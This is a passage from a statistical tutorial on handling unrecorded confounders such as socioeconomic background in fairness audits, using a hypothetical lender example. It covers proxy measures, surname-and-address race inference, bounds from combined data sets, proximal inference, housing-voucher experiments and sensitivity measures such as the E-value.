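A measure of socioeconomic background has to classify nearly 90% of people correctly to remove half of the confounding. Few measures are likely to be that accurate, because socioeconomic background is so loosely defined.

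Binkytė and colleagues use a candidate's postcode as the proxy for background in their hiring example, because salary and possessions are hard to record accurately. If "flagged" counts as low background, the lender's postcode band is right for 80% of people, so an auditor who wanted to know whether political belief affects default could adjust for postcode. With the earlier table of groups, 15.5% of group 1 and 9.5% of group 0 default. Background explains the whole 6-point gap, but adjusting for postcode still leaves 4.1 points of it. Ethnicity had the same weight, 4.1 points, in the earlier regression that included postcode but not background.

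An auditor who knows how often a measure is wrong can correct for the error, and Binkytė and colleagues take a general result of this kind from Pearl. Let n be the true number of low-background applicants among the 500 in the flagged band. The measure should mark 0.8n + 0.2(500 − n) people as low. It marks 340, so n is 400. The same calculation for the 85 defaulters, 65 of whom are marked as low, gives 80 with a low background. Dividing 80 by 400 recovers the true default rate of 20%, and repeating the calculation for the rest of the table brings the adjusted gap to zero.

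The correction is sensitive to the assumed accuracy of the measure. An auditor who assumed the measure was right for 85% of people, when it was right for 80%, would still find a gap of 3.2 points. To learn the measure's true accuracy, the auditor would need a sample of applicants whose background is reliably known.

### Area averages

Auditors often use an area deprivation score instead of a personal measure. If one score covers the whole flagged band, it adds nothing to the postcode. Suppose instead that the auditor has census figures for ten small areas, each with 100 applicants, and that the applicants resemble the other residents:

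| Areas | Applicants | Low background | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four in the flagged band | 400 | 90% | 74 (18.5%) |
| One in the flagged band | 100 | 40% | 11 (11%) |
| One outside the band | 100 | 60% | 14 (14%) |
| Four outside the band | 400 | 10% | 26 (6.5%) |

Labeling each applicant's background as low or high according to the majority in their area is right for 84% of applicants, but it misclassifies everyone whose background differs from that majority. Adjusting for this label leaves a gap of 4.5 points.

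Regressing on the percentage of low-background residents seems to solve the problem. In every row, the default rate is 5% plus 15 percentage points times that share, so the estimated effect of the band is zero, which is correct in the background model.

But the same figures fit a model in which a person's own background is irrelevant and living among poorer people raises everyone's risk, perhaps because there is less work nearby. In that model, someone who moves from a typical flagged area (18.5%) to a typical unflagged one (6.5%) becomes much less likely to default. The regression coefficient for the band is again zero, because the area's share of low-background residents already accounts for the effect of living there. So the auditor gets the same reassuring result whether or not the neighbourhood itself raises the risk of default.

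To tell the two models apart, the auditor would need to compare people of different backgrounds in the same area, but an area average gives everyone there the same value.

### Attributes inferred from names and addresses

When the missing variable is race, US regulators and firms often estimate it from a person's surname and address. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, multiplies two probabilities for each group r:

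P(r | surname, area) ∝ P(r | surname) × P(area | r)

Suppose 60% of people with some surname are White and 40% are Black, and an area holds 1 in 1,000 of all White people and 4 in 1,000 of all Black people. Someone with that surname who lives in that area has a 73% chance of being Black (1.6 out of 2.2), so adding the address changes the best guess from White to Black.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, checked a version that also uses first names against voter records from North Carolina, where people report their own race. They assigned each of 1.85 million voters the average monthly car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. They then measured the gap between Black and White voters in several ways:

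| Monthly premium, Black minus White | Reported race | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | $2.66 | $3.42 |
| Controls for age and sex | $2.55 | $3.26 |
| Also for ZIP-code income, poverty and unemployment | $1.74 | $2.27 |

Misclassification on its own should have made the gap smaller. The method labels some White people Black and some Black people White, which pulls the two groups' averages together. Xin and colleagues isolated this effect by assigning every voter the average premium of their true group and then regrouping them by label. From their counts, people labelled Black would pay $2.08 more than White voters, and people labelled White would pay $0.37 more, so the gap would shrink to $1.71.

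The actual estimate was twice that, because the errors vary by location. Xin and colleagues found larger errors in ZIP codes whose racial mix differed most from the state's, and the errors were still correlated with premiums after controlling for racial mix and socioeconomic conditions. A method that uses addresses to guess race will tend to label people in mostly Black areas as Black. If premiums are also higher there, the estimated racial gap will include some of the difference in premiums between areas.

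The data exaggerate this mechanism somewhat. Each voter's premium was an average for their place, age and sex, so race could be related to it only through those three variables. Individual premiums would also vary with driving record and credit history, and the errors might then shrink the gap instead.

The 73.9% accuracy the paper reports for Black voters is the share of people labelled Black who were Black. The method labelled only 65% of Black voters as Black and 32% as White.

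In the lender example, two equally accurate ways of guessing applicants' backgrounds give very different estimates of the approval gap, which is actually 24 percentage points. If an auditor guesses that everyone in the flagged band belongs to group 1 and everyone else to group 0, the guess is right for 620 of 1,000 applicants, and the estimated gap is 100 points. If a different guess is also right for 62% of applicants but its errors are unrelated to approval, the estimated gap is 5.8 points. An auditor who infers background from addresses could misestimate the gap in the same way.

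### Linking two data sets

The lender knows who defaults but not who grew up poor. A census office may have that information, but it lacks the default records. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) treats this as a problem of combining two files. The main file holds decisions, outcomes and proxies such as surname and ZIP code. The auxiliary file holds the same proxies and the protected class. No common identifier links people across the two files.

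"Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination" considers the case where one file records decisions and a separate auxiliary file records the protected class. It proves that the two files generally do not fix a disparity to a single value, and it computes the smallest range consistent with both. The paper was written with race in mind, but the same reasoning applies to socioeconomic background. For example, the auxiliary file might show that 80% of people in the flagged band and 20% outside it have a low background, but this does not identify which people in the decision file do.

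Approval by this lender is an exception, because the auditor can calculate the exact rates from the two files. The lender refuses all 500 people in the band, 400 of whom have a low background, and approves all 500 outside it, 100 of whom have a low background. It therefore approves 20% of low-background applicants and 80% of high-background ones, and the auditor can calculate this 60-point difference without knowing anyone's background. This works because everyone with the same postcode gets the same decision. Kallus and colleagues call the conditions for an exact answer unrealistically strong, but a lender with one input can meet them.

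The files are consistent with a wide range of gaps in default rate between the two backgrounds. The flagged band has 85 defaulters and 100 high-background residents, so all, some or none of the defaulters could have a high background. The same is true outside the band. The low-background default rate could therefore be anywhere from 25 points below the high-background rate to 25 points above it, and the true difference is 15 points.

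The two files also narrow the bounds on the effect of living in the band, provided that background is the only common cause of postcode and default:

| What the auditor assumes or has | Effect of living in the band |
|---|---|
| The lender's files only | −45.5 to 54.5 points |
| Also the share of low-background people in each band | −9.4 to 37.5 points |
| Also that low-background people default at least as often in each band | −9.4 to 9 points |

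The highest value, 37.5, would require all the defaulters in both bands to have a high background, which is hard to believe. The last row excludes that case but still includes both the background model and the local-work model. Kallus and colleagues argue that a single estimate from such data is spurious and that an auditor should report the range. A wide range at least shows the reader how much the missing variable matters.

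The shares in the auxiliary file must describe the lender's applicants. If the poorest residents of the band never apply for loans, census figures will overstate how many applicants have a low socioeconomic background, and even the exact answer about approval will be wrong.

An organisation with access to names and identity numbers can avoid much of this by linking the files person by person. Xin and colleagues recommend looking at trusted third parties that could link the files without showing the lender anyone's protected attributes. The linked credit records of Bakker and colleagues show that at least parental income can be obtained this way. The auditor could then use ordinary adjustment, to the extent that parental income captures the background that matters.

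### Two proxies and negative controls

With one flawed measure of background, a spurious gap of 6.6 points remained, but two such measures can sometimes remove it. Suppose the auditor knows what kind of school each applicant went to and what jobs their parents did. Suppose also that each measure classifies background correctly for 80% of people, and that its errors are unrelated to the other measure's errors, to postcode and to default.

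| Band and school | Applicants | Parents' jobs measured as low | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, low | 340 | 260 (76%) | 65 (19.1%) |
| Flagged, high | 160 | 80 (50%) | 20 (12.5%) |
| Outside, low | 160 | 80 (50%) | 20 (12.5%) |
| Outside, high | 340 | 80 (24%) | 20 (5.9%) |

The middle two rows contain people from different bands who went to different kinds of school. Half of each group had parents with low-status jobs, which suggests that the two groups have the same mix of backgrounds, and their default rates are equal. Dividing people by type of school produces groups with different mixes of backgrounds, and the parents' jobs show which groups have the same mix.

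Statisticians call this proximal inference. Write z for the school measure and w for parents' jobs. The auditor looks for a function h that satisfies, for each band x and each value of z,

Σ_w h(w, x) × P(w | z, x) = P(Y | z, x)

and then calculates

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_w h(w, x) × P(w)

In both bands, h is 25% for applicants whose parents had low-status jobs and 0% for others. These values are weights that make the equations balance, not default rates of real people. Half of all applicants had parents with low-status jobs, so averaging h over all applicants gives 12.5% for each band. The estimated effect is therefore zero, which is correct.

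The method replaces the record of background with assumptions about the proxies. School must be linked to default only through background, an assumption that fails if a good school leads to a better-paid job. Postcode and school must not affect the parents' jobs. The errors in the two measures must also be independent. If both misjudge the same families, for example those who lost their money after the child left school, the correction is incomplete, and if the second measure copies the first, the gap returns to 6.6 points. Finally, the proxies must distinguish at least as many kinds of people as the hidden variable does, so two yes-or-no measures can't stand in for wealth, income and parents' education together.

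A simpler check uses a negative control, an outcome that the supposed cause can't have affected. An applicant's present postcode can't have made them miss a payment before they moved there. If 17% of people now in the flagged band had missed a payment before they moved in, compared with 8% of people now outside it, something other than the present address produced that difference. This would count against the local-work model in its pure form but would not rule it out, because people often move between similar places, and a lack of work near the old address might explain the earlier missed payments.

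### Evidence from people who move

The two models predict different outcomes when someone moves, so the most direct test is to look at moves unrelated to background. Suppose a city holds a lottery among 1,000 residents of the flagged band and offers the 500 winners a voucher for housing outside the band. Half of the winners use the voucher.

| | Background model | Local-work model |
|---|---|---|
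| Default among people without a voucher | 17% | 17% |
| Default among people offered one | 17% | 12.5% |
| Difference | 0 | −4.5 points |
| Difference divided by the half who moved | 0 | −9 points |

Because vouchers are offered at random, the families offered one have the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, apart from chance differences. The auditor has to compare everyone offered a voucher with everyone who wasn't. Comparing those who moved with those who stayed would let background confound the result again, since families with savings or relatives elsewhere may find it easier to move. Dividing the difference in average outcomes between the offered and non-offered groups by the share who moved because of the voucher gives the effect of moving on those families, which may differ from the effect on others.

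With 500 people in each group, the difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the experiment could easily miss a real effect. It would need nearly 2,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. A voucher also pays part of the rent, which leaves families more money to repay a loan, so the auditor might mistake an effect of the subsidy for an effect of the neighbourhood.

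Moving to Opportunity, a US government experiment that began in 1994, used a lottery to divide about 4,600 families in public housing into three groups. One group received vouchers that they could use only in low-poverty areas, another received ordinary vouchers, and the third received none. Adults who were offered the restricted vouchers did not later earn measurably more, but children whose families moved before they were teenagers earned more as adults. If loan default follows the same pattern, most of the harm comes from the neighbourhood where people grew up, which is part of background in the lender's graph, and little comes from their current postcode.

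Natural experiments are cheaper. A city may demolish a housing estate, forcing families to leave regardless of their circumstances. But an auditor has to check what the event changed. If the lender redraws its bands, some people change from flagged to unflagged without moving. Comparing their loans before and after shows how the flag affects decisions, but not how the neighbourhood affects them, because their neighbourhood has not changed.

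## How strong hidden confounding would have to be

A voucher lottery takes years, and most auditors have to report without one. If they adjust only for what the lender recorded, they assume that nothing hidden affects both postcode and default, and they attribute all 9 points of the default gap to living in the flagged band. If they allow a hidden confounder of any strength, the effect could be anything from −45.5 to 54.5 points. Between these two extremes, auditors can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how the conclusion changes as the assumed confounder gets stronger, and how strong it would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

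The approach comes from the 1950s debate over smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed that a hidden trait could explain the association only if it was more common among smokers than non-smokers by at least the same factor as lung cancer was. In the lending example, the default rates of 17% and 8% give a ratio of 2.125, so a hidden trait would have to be at least 2.125 times as common in the band.

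From here on, the lender has no record of background. The true effect of the band is still zero, so we can see how each method performs when a confounder explains the entire association.

### The E-value

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived a stricter condition that takes both links of the confounder into account. Let R_X be how many times as common the confounder is in the flagged band as outside it, and R_Y how many times as likely people with it are to default. The largest risk ratio that the confounder can produce by itself is

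(R_X × R_Y) ÷ (R_X + R_Y − 1)

Low background is four times as common in the band (80% against 20%) and makes default four times as likely (20% against 5%). It could therefore produce a ratio of up to 16 ÷ 7, or 2.29, which is more than the observed 2.125. (It would produce the full 2.29 if everyone in the band and a quarter of the people outside it had a low background.)

If both links are equally strong, each has to be at least

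RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 2.125 + √(2.125 × 1.125) = 3.67

where RR is the observed risk ratio. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, named this threshold the E-value. A confounder with both links below 3.67 can't explain the lender's gap. One link can be weaker if the other is stronger:

| Times as common in the flagged band | Times as likely to default, at least |
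|---|---|
| 2.5 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 4.9 |
| 3.67 | 3.67 |
| 4 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 2.4 |

The formula holds for a confounder with any number of categories, or for several confounders taken together. It doesn't account for sampling error, so auditors usually also apply it to the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. For the lender, the 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from 1.49 to 3.03, and the E-value for 1.49 is about 2.3.

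The E-value of 3.67, which may seem reassuringly high, depends on the auditor describing the outcome as default rather than repayment. In the same table, repayment is 92% outside the band and 83% inside it, a ratio of 1.11, which gives an E-value of only 1.46. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* also lets analysts use an odds ratio in place of the risk ratio if the outcome is rarer than 15%. Default meets that condition at 12.5%, and using its odds ratio of 2.36 would raise the E-value from 3.67 to 4.14.

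### Contours and the robustness value

The omitted-variable formula measures the same two links in percentage points, and any pair of strengths whose product is 0.09 removes the lender's gap:

| Difference between the bands | Effect on default |
|---|---|
| 90 points | 10 points |
| 60 points | 15 points |
| 30 points | 30 points |
| 15 points | 60 points |

These pairs lie on a curve, or contour, on a chart with one strength on each axis. Pairs with a product of 0.05 lie on a lower contour and would leave a gap of 4 points.

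These units suit a yes-or-no trait, but it is less clear how to apply them to wealth or a mixture of influences. Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett therefore measured both strengths as shares of variation explained. Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML*, explain the method and a newer version that works with machine-learning estimates. For a linear model like the lender's, the worst case is

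bias² = R²_Y × R²_X ÷ (1 − R²_X) × V

R²_X is the share of the variation in postcode that the confounder explains. R²_Y is the share of the variation in default remaining after accounting for postcode that the confounder explains. V, which is 0.429 for the lender, is that remaining variance divided by the variance of postcode. Background explains 36% of the variation in postcode and 3.35% of the remaining variation in default, so the squared bias is 0.0335 × 0.5625 × 0.429 = 0.0081, which is 0.09 squared.

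The robustness value is the point on the contour where the two shares are equal. For the lender it is 12.8%, or about 7% if the confounder only has to make the gap statistically insignificant. A confounder that explains less than 12.8% of both can't remove the gap. But one that is closely tied to postcode can remove it while explaining much less of the variation in default. Background explains only about 3% of that variation and still accounts for the whole gap, so the difficulty of predicting individual defaults isn't a reason to dismiss hidden confounding.

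### The marginal sensitivity model

A third method limits only the link between the confounder and the input, and allows any effect on the outcome. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, state the limit for a yes-or-no input as

1/Γ ≤ odds(X | z) ÷ odds(X | z, u) ≤ Γ

Here z stands for the recorded covariates and u for the hidden confounder. Learning u can multiply or divide a person's odds of living in the band by no more than Γ. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. Half of the lender's applicants live in the band, so the overall odds are 1 to 1. The odds are 4 to 1 for low-background applicants and 1 to 4 for high-background applicants, so Γ has to be at least 4 to allow for background.

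With a limit of 2, the people outside the band would default at between half and twice the residents' rate if they lived there, or 8.5% to 34%. The residents would default at between 4% and 16% if they lived outside. The smallest possible effect combines the lowest rate in the band with the highest rate outside it:

(17% + 8.5%) ÷ 2 − (8% + 16%) ÷ 2 = 0.75 points

Other limits give

| Limit, Γ | Effect of living in the flagged band |
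|---|---|
| 1 | 9 points |
| 1.5 | 4.2 to 14.6 points |
| 2 | 0.8 to 19.5 points |
| 2.125 | 0 to 20.7 points |
| 3 | −4.7 to 28.7 points |
| 4 | −9.4 to 37.5 points |
| None | −45.5 to 54.5 points |

The range first includes zero at 2.125, the observed risk ratio. At 4, it matches the range the auditor could calculate earlier from the share of low-background people in each band.

The same 9-point gap has an E-value of 3.67, a robustness value of 12.8% and a tipping point of 2.125 in the marginal sensitivity model. These figures are on different scales, so an auditor who reports one has to explain what it measures.

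### Hidden confounding in fairness audits

Testing for counterfactual fairness requires estimating the unrecorded influences on each person, so a predictor can pass the test and still be unfair if there is a hidden confounder. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, studied how unfair such a predictor can be. They fitted a causal model with no hidden confounding and built a predictor that was fair under that model. They then evaluated the predictor in a second model, in which the unrecorded influences on different inputs were correlated. They measured the strength of confounding by the largest correlation they allowed, and unfairness by the average squared difference between a person's prediction and the one they would have received as a member of another group. Both models assume that the unrecorded influences are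 normally distributed and add to each input.

Kilbertus and colleagues applied this method to the US law school data that Kusner and colleagues had used. They let the unrecorded influences on college grades and admission test scores correlate, as they might if some students had private tutoring. Unfairness jumped as the correlation moved away from zero, rose slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then climbed again. They suspected that the first jump came from a slightly wrong model and the final climb from numerical instability. They found a similar curve in a survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service, where they predicted health from satisfaction with the job, managers and organisation, with race as the protected attribute.

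In both data sets, the fair predictor scored better than ordinary predictors at every strength of confounding, whether or not the ordinary predictors used race. But the scores aren't directly comparable, because Kilbertus and colleagues scored the ordinary predictors by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's. Schröder and colleagues add that the method covers only hidden causes that the inputs share. It would miss a hidden cause, such as the parents' ethnicity, that affects both a person's ethnicity and an input.

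Their own method bounds the direct, indirect and spurious parts of a gap when something hidden may affect the protected attribute together with the outcome, a mediator or a recorded confounder. It uses a generalised version of the marginal sensitivity model to limit how strong the hidden confounding can be, with separate limits for the mediators and the outcome. An audit of a model's own predictions needs only the limit for the mediators, because the prediction is a known function of the inputs. In the lending example, a hidden cause can influence the decision only through the postcode.

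On simulated data, the bounds contained the true effects whenever the limit was high enough. Schröder and colleagues also trained a model to keep the worst case close to zero and compared it with two others:

| Model | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Fair if nothing is hidden | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Fair in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

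These are averages over only five runs, and the direct effect in the middle row had a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. They also predicted prison sentences for drug offenders from a US survey of inmates. The ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while the worst-case model predicted similar sentences for both groups. This shows that the method works as designed, because the training pushed the model towards equal treatment, but nobody knows the true effects in those data.

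In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) audited real decisions about Paxlovid, a drug for COVID-19, to see whether patients who would have died without it received it at the same rate in each racial group. Nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment, so the researchers estimated the risk of death from records made before the drug was available. This assumes that patients with the same records faced the same risk afterwards. They selected eligible outpatients from 7.1 million patients with confirmed COVID-19 at 76 US centres.

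Doctors may know things about a patient that the records omit. If 90 of 100 patients would die untreated and doctors treat 50, at least 40 of the 90 must receive the drug, whatever the doctors know. But COVID-19 deaths were much rarer, so the bounds were useless without a limit on hidden confounding. Byun and colleagues therefore limited the ratio between the chance of treatment for patients who would survive untreated and the chance for patients with the same records who would die. Black patients who would have died untreated were treated less often than White ones under any limit up to 1.11, and less often than Asian ones under any limit up to 1.21.

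For comparison, they calculated how much diabetes, which raises the risk from COVID-19, changed a patient's chance of treatment. The largest ratio was 1.09. They concluded that the disparity is real unless a hidden confounder has more influence than diabetes. This is good evidence that a single confounder of that strength doesn't explain the disparity, although the margin between 1.09 and 1.11 is narrow. Two hidden factors, each as strong as diabetes, could together reach 1.09 × 1.09, or about 1.19, which would undermine the comparison with White patients but not the one with Asian patients.

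Byun and colleagues tested whether the gap exists, not what caused it. Poverty could distort their measurement if it affects both the chance of treatment and the risk of death. But if poverty only explains why Black patients received the drug less often, the gap still exists.

Records can also mislead for reasons other than hidden confounding. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) studied three: wrong outcome labels, people missing from the sample, and policies of the organisation that affect the outcome, such as the interest rate it charges. All 14 standard data sets they examined had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three. On the Adult census data, they trained a predictor to have equal error rates across groups. With up to 5% of labels wrong and 5% of the population missing, the true difference in error rates could be as large as the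 measure allows.

Differences in approval rates were the most robust, and measures of whether predictions are equally reliable across groups were the most fragile. For example, the lender's 24-point approval gap doesn't involve defaults, so errors in the default records can't change it. The 9-point default gap consists of 45 extra defaults in the flagged band, and errors in 4.5% of the 1,000 records could have produced it. These results assume the worst case, since real errors would rarely all shift a gap in the same direction.

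### Choosing a plausible strength

The auditor can't tell from the lender's files how strong the hidden confounding is, and so has to argue for a limit on it. Ding and VanderWeele call their method free of assumptions, but they apply that description only to some statements. An auditor can say without assumptions that a confounder needs at least one link of 3.67 or more to explain the gap. But the auditor has to assume a limit on the hidden confounding to say that it leaves an effect of at least 4 points.

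Auditors often choose the limit by benchmarking, as Byun and colleagues did with diabetes. They measure the strength of an important recorded covariate and argue that no hidden confounder is likely to be stronger. This can fail badly for socioeconomic background. Suppose the lender records whether applicants have spent five years in the same job and, as in the earlier example, half of every group has. Of those who have, 6% default, compared with 19% of the rest. This 13-point difference is nearly as large as the effect of background, but job record is unrelated to postcode, so adjusting for it leaves the 9-point gap unchanged. A hidden confounder benchmarked against job record would therefore explain none of the gap, even if the auditor assumed it was ten times as strong.

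An auditor who benchmarks hidden confounding against a poor measure of background can still underestimate it. Adjusting for the measure that was right for 80% of people reduced the gap from 9 points to 6.6, but the rest of the gap was also due to background. The part of background that the measure missed accounts for nearly three times as much of the gap as the part it captured. An auditor who assumed that the remaining confounding was no stronger than what the adjustment removed would wrongly conclude that at least 4.2 points were real.

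Bach and colleagues describe how analysts at the travel company Booking.com had to make this judgement. The analysts wanted to know whether buying an extra, such as a taxi transfer, leads customers to make more bookings later. Loyal customers might do both, and the company had no direct measure of loyalty. To protect confidentiality, the published figures come from simulated data. In that data, each purchase seemed to cause 0.123 extra bookings, with a robustness value of 5.4%. A confounder as strong as the customer's membership status could reduce the estimate to 0.084, or to 0.071 allowing for sampling error.

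Bach and colleagues correctly took this as evidence of a positive effect. But the true value in the simulation was 0.070, just outside that range, so the benchmark understated the possible bias. In the company's real data, the effect could have been negative if hidden confounding was as strong as all the recorded signs of loyalty together. The company's analysts and other experts considered this implausible. They may have been right, but the conclusion depended on their judgement.

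It is also hard to judge whether a limit is plausible if nobody can picture what it means. *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (Jun and Zincenko, 2026) therefore measures hidden confounding by the number of hidden types of people, such as people with different levels of skill. In data on a US job-training programme, the estimated effect of training was about 0.07 under a standard model with one type. The data were also consistent with two, three or four types. With two types, the effect was either 0.28 or 0.56. With three or more, the range of possible effects was as wide as with no limit on the number of types.

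In this case, hidden confounding may have concealed a larger effect. The number of types is easier to discuss than an odds ratio, but the basic method assumes that outcomes within each type are normally distributed. The method would suit an outcome such as income better than whether someone defaults, because a single yes-or-no record per person isn't enough to determine how many types there are.

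### Fixing the limit in advance

The two sides of a dispute can use the same calculation to support different conclusions by choosing different limits. The lender might choose a limit of 1.5 from the table above and report that living in the flagged band adds at least 4 points to the risk of default. A refused applicant might choose a limit of 4 and reply that it may add nothing. In a dispute over a gap between ethnic groups, the firm would often want a high limit, so that hidden differences could explain the gap, while its critics would want a low one.

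The best reply is to set the limit on confounding before anyone sees the results, and to publish the whole curve so that readers who reject the limit can apply their own. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* mentions a plan that fixed the sample, hypotheses and definitions of treatment and outcome in advance, but does not say whether the plan also fixed the limits on confounding.

*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* proposes that a firm commit to a causal graph before it deploys a system, and that the audit report results for a fixed set of confounding strengths. It measures harm as the share of people whose decision would change if their protected attribute changed along forbidden paths. In simulated credit data with direct sex discrimination, this share was 43%. At the strongest confounding tested, the lower confidence limit was still about 21%, above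 the paper's 5% threshold. In a German data set of 1,000 credit records, the share was 20.4% and the lower limit never fell below 17.2%.

The paper doesn't explain why its range of confounding strengths ends where it does. The choice of graph affects the result more than the confounding does. When the researchers removed the forbidden arrow from sex to the outcome, the measured harm fell from 43% to 1.2%. A firm that committed to that graph would pass the audit, so someone other than the firm should review both the graph and the limit on confounding strength.

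For socioeconomic background, the auditor can take the limit from outside sources. In the American credit records described earlier, people from the poorest fifth of families were 3.1 times as likely as those from the richest fifth to have a seriously overdue payment by age 30. Suppose census figures show that low background is four times as common in the flagged band. By Ding and VanderWeele's formula, a confounder with these two strengths could produce a risk ratio of up to

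(4 × 3.1) ÷ (4 + 3.1 − 1) = 2.03

Dividing the observed 2.125 by this leaves a ratio of at least 1.05. With sampling error, it could be as low as 0.73, so the auditor can't rule out that living in the band has no effect. An auditor who ignored sampling error would wrongly conclude that a small effect remained. This limit is much more useful than one based on job records, but it is imperfect because overdue payments are a broader measure than loan default, and the true ratio for the lender's loans is 4.

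### Wording the findings

The auditor can report an effect or a gap if the whole range, including sampling error, stays on one side of zero for hidden confounding up to the agreed limit. To report no effect worth worrying about, the auditor can use the equivalence test described earlier, with the range widened to allow for hidden confounding. If the results support neither conclusion, the finding is undecided.

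| Finding | Suitable wording | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Positive (Paxlovid) | "Black patients who would have died untreated received the drug less often than White ones, unless unrecorded information changed the chance of treatment by a factor of more than 1.11." | "Confounding cannot explain the gap." |
| Negative (lender, background recorded) | "Living in the flagged band changes the default rate by less than 5 points either way, provided that causes we did not record account for less than 0.9 points." | "Postcode has no effect on default." |
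| Undecided (lender, background not recorded) | "Default is 9 points higher in the flagged band. Hidden confounding within the agreed limit, together with sampling error, could explain all of it." | "We found no evidence that postcode affects default." |

The 0.9 points in the negative finding are the part of the 5-point tolerance left after allowing for sampling error, since the interval for the effect with background recorded was −4.1 to 4.1 points. The auditor can check whether a suspected cause would add more bias than this. If divorce raises the risk of default by 20 points and is 4 points more common in the band, it adds 0.8 points of bias, slightly less than 0.9, so the finding still holds.

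The undecided finding is the easiest to misreport, because readers can mistake "no evidence of an effect" for evidence that there is none. The auditor should state what information would settle the question, which in the lender's case could be parental income for a large enough sample of applicants.
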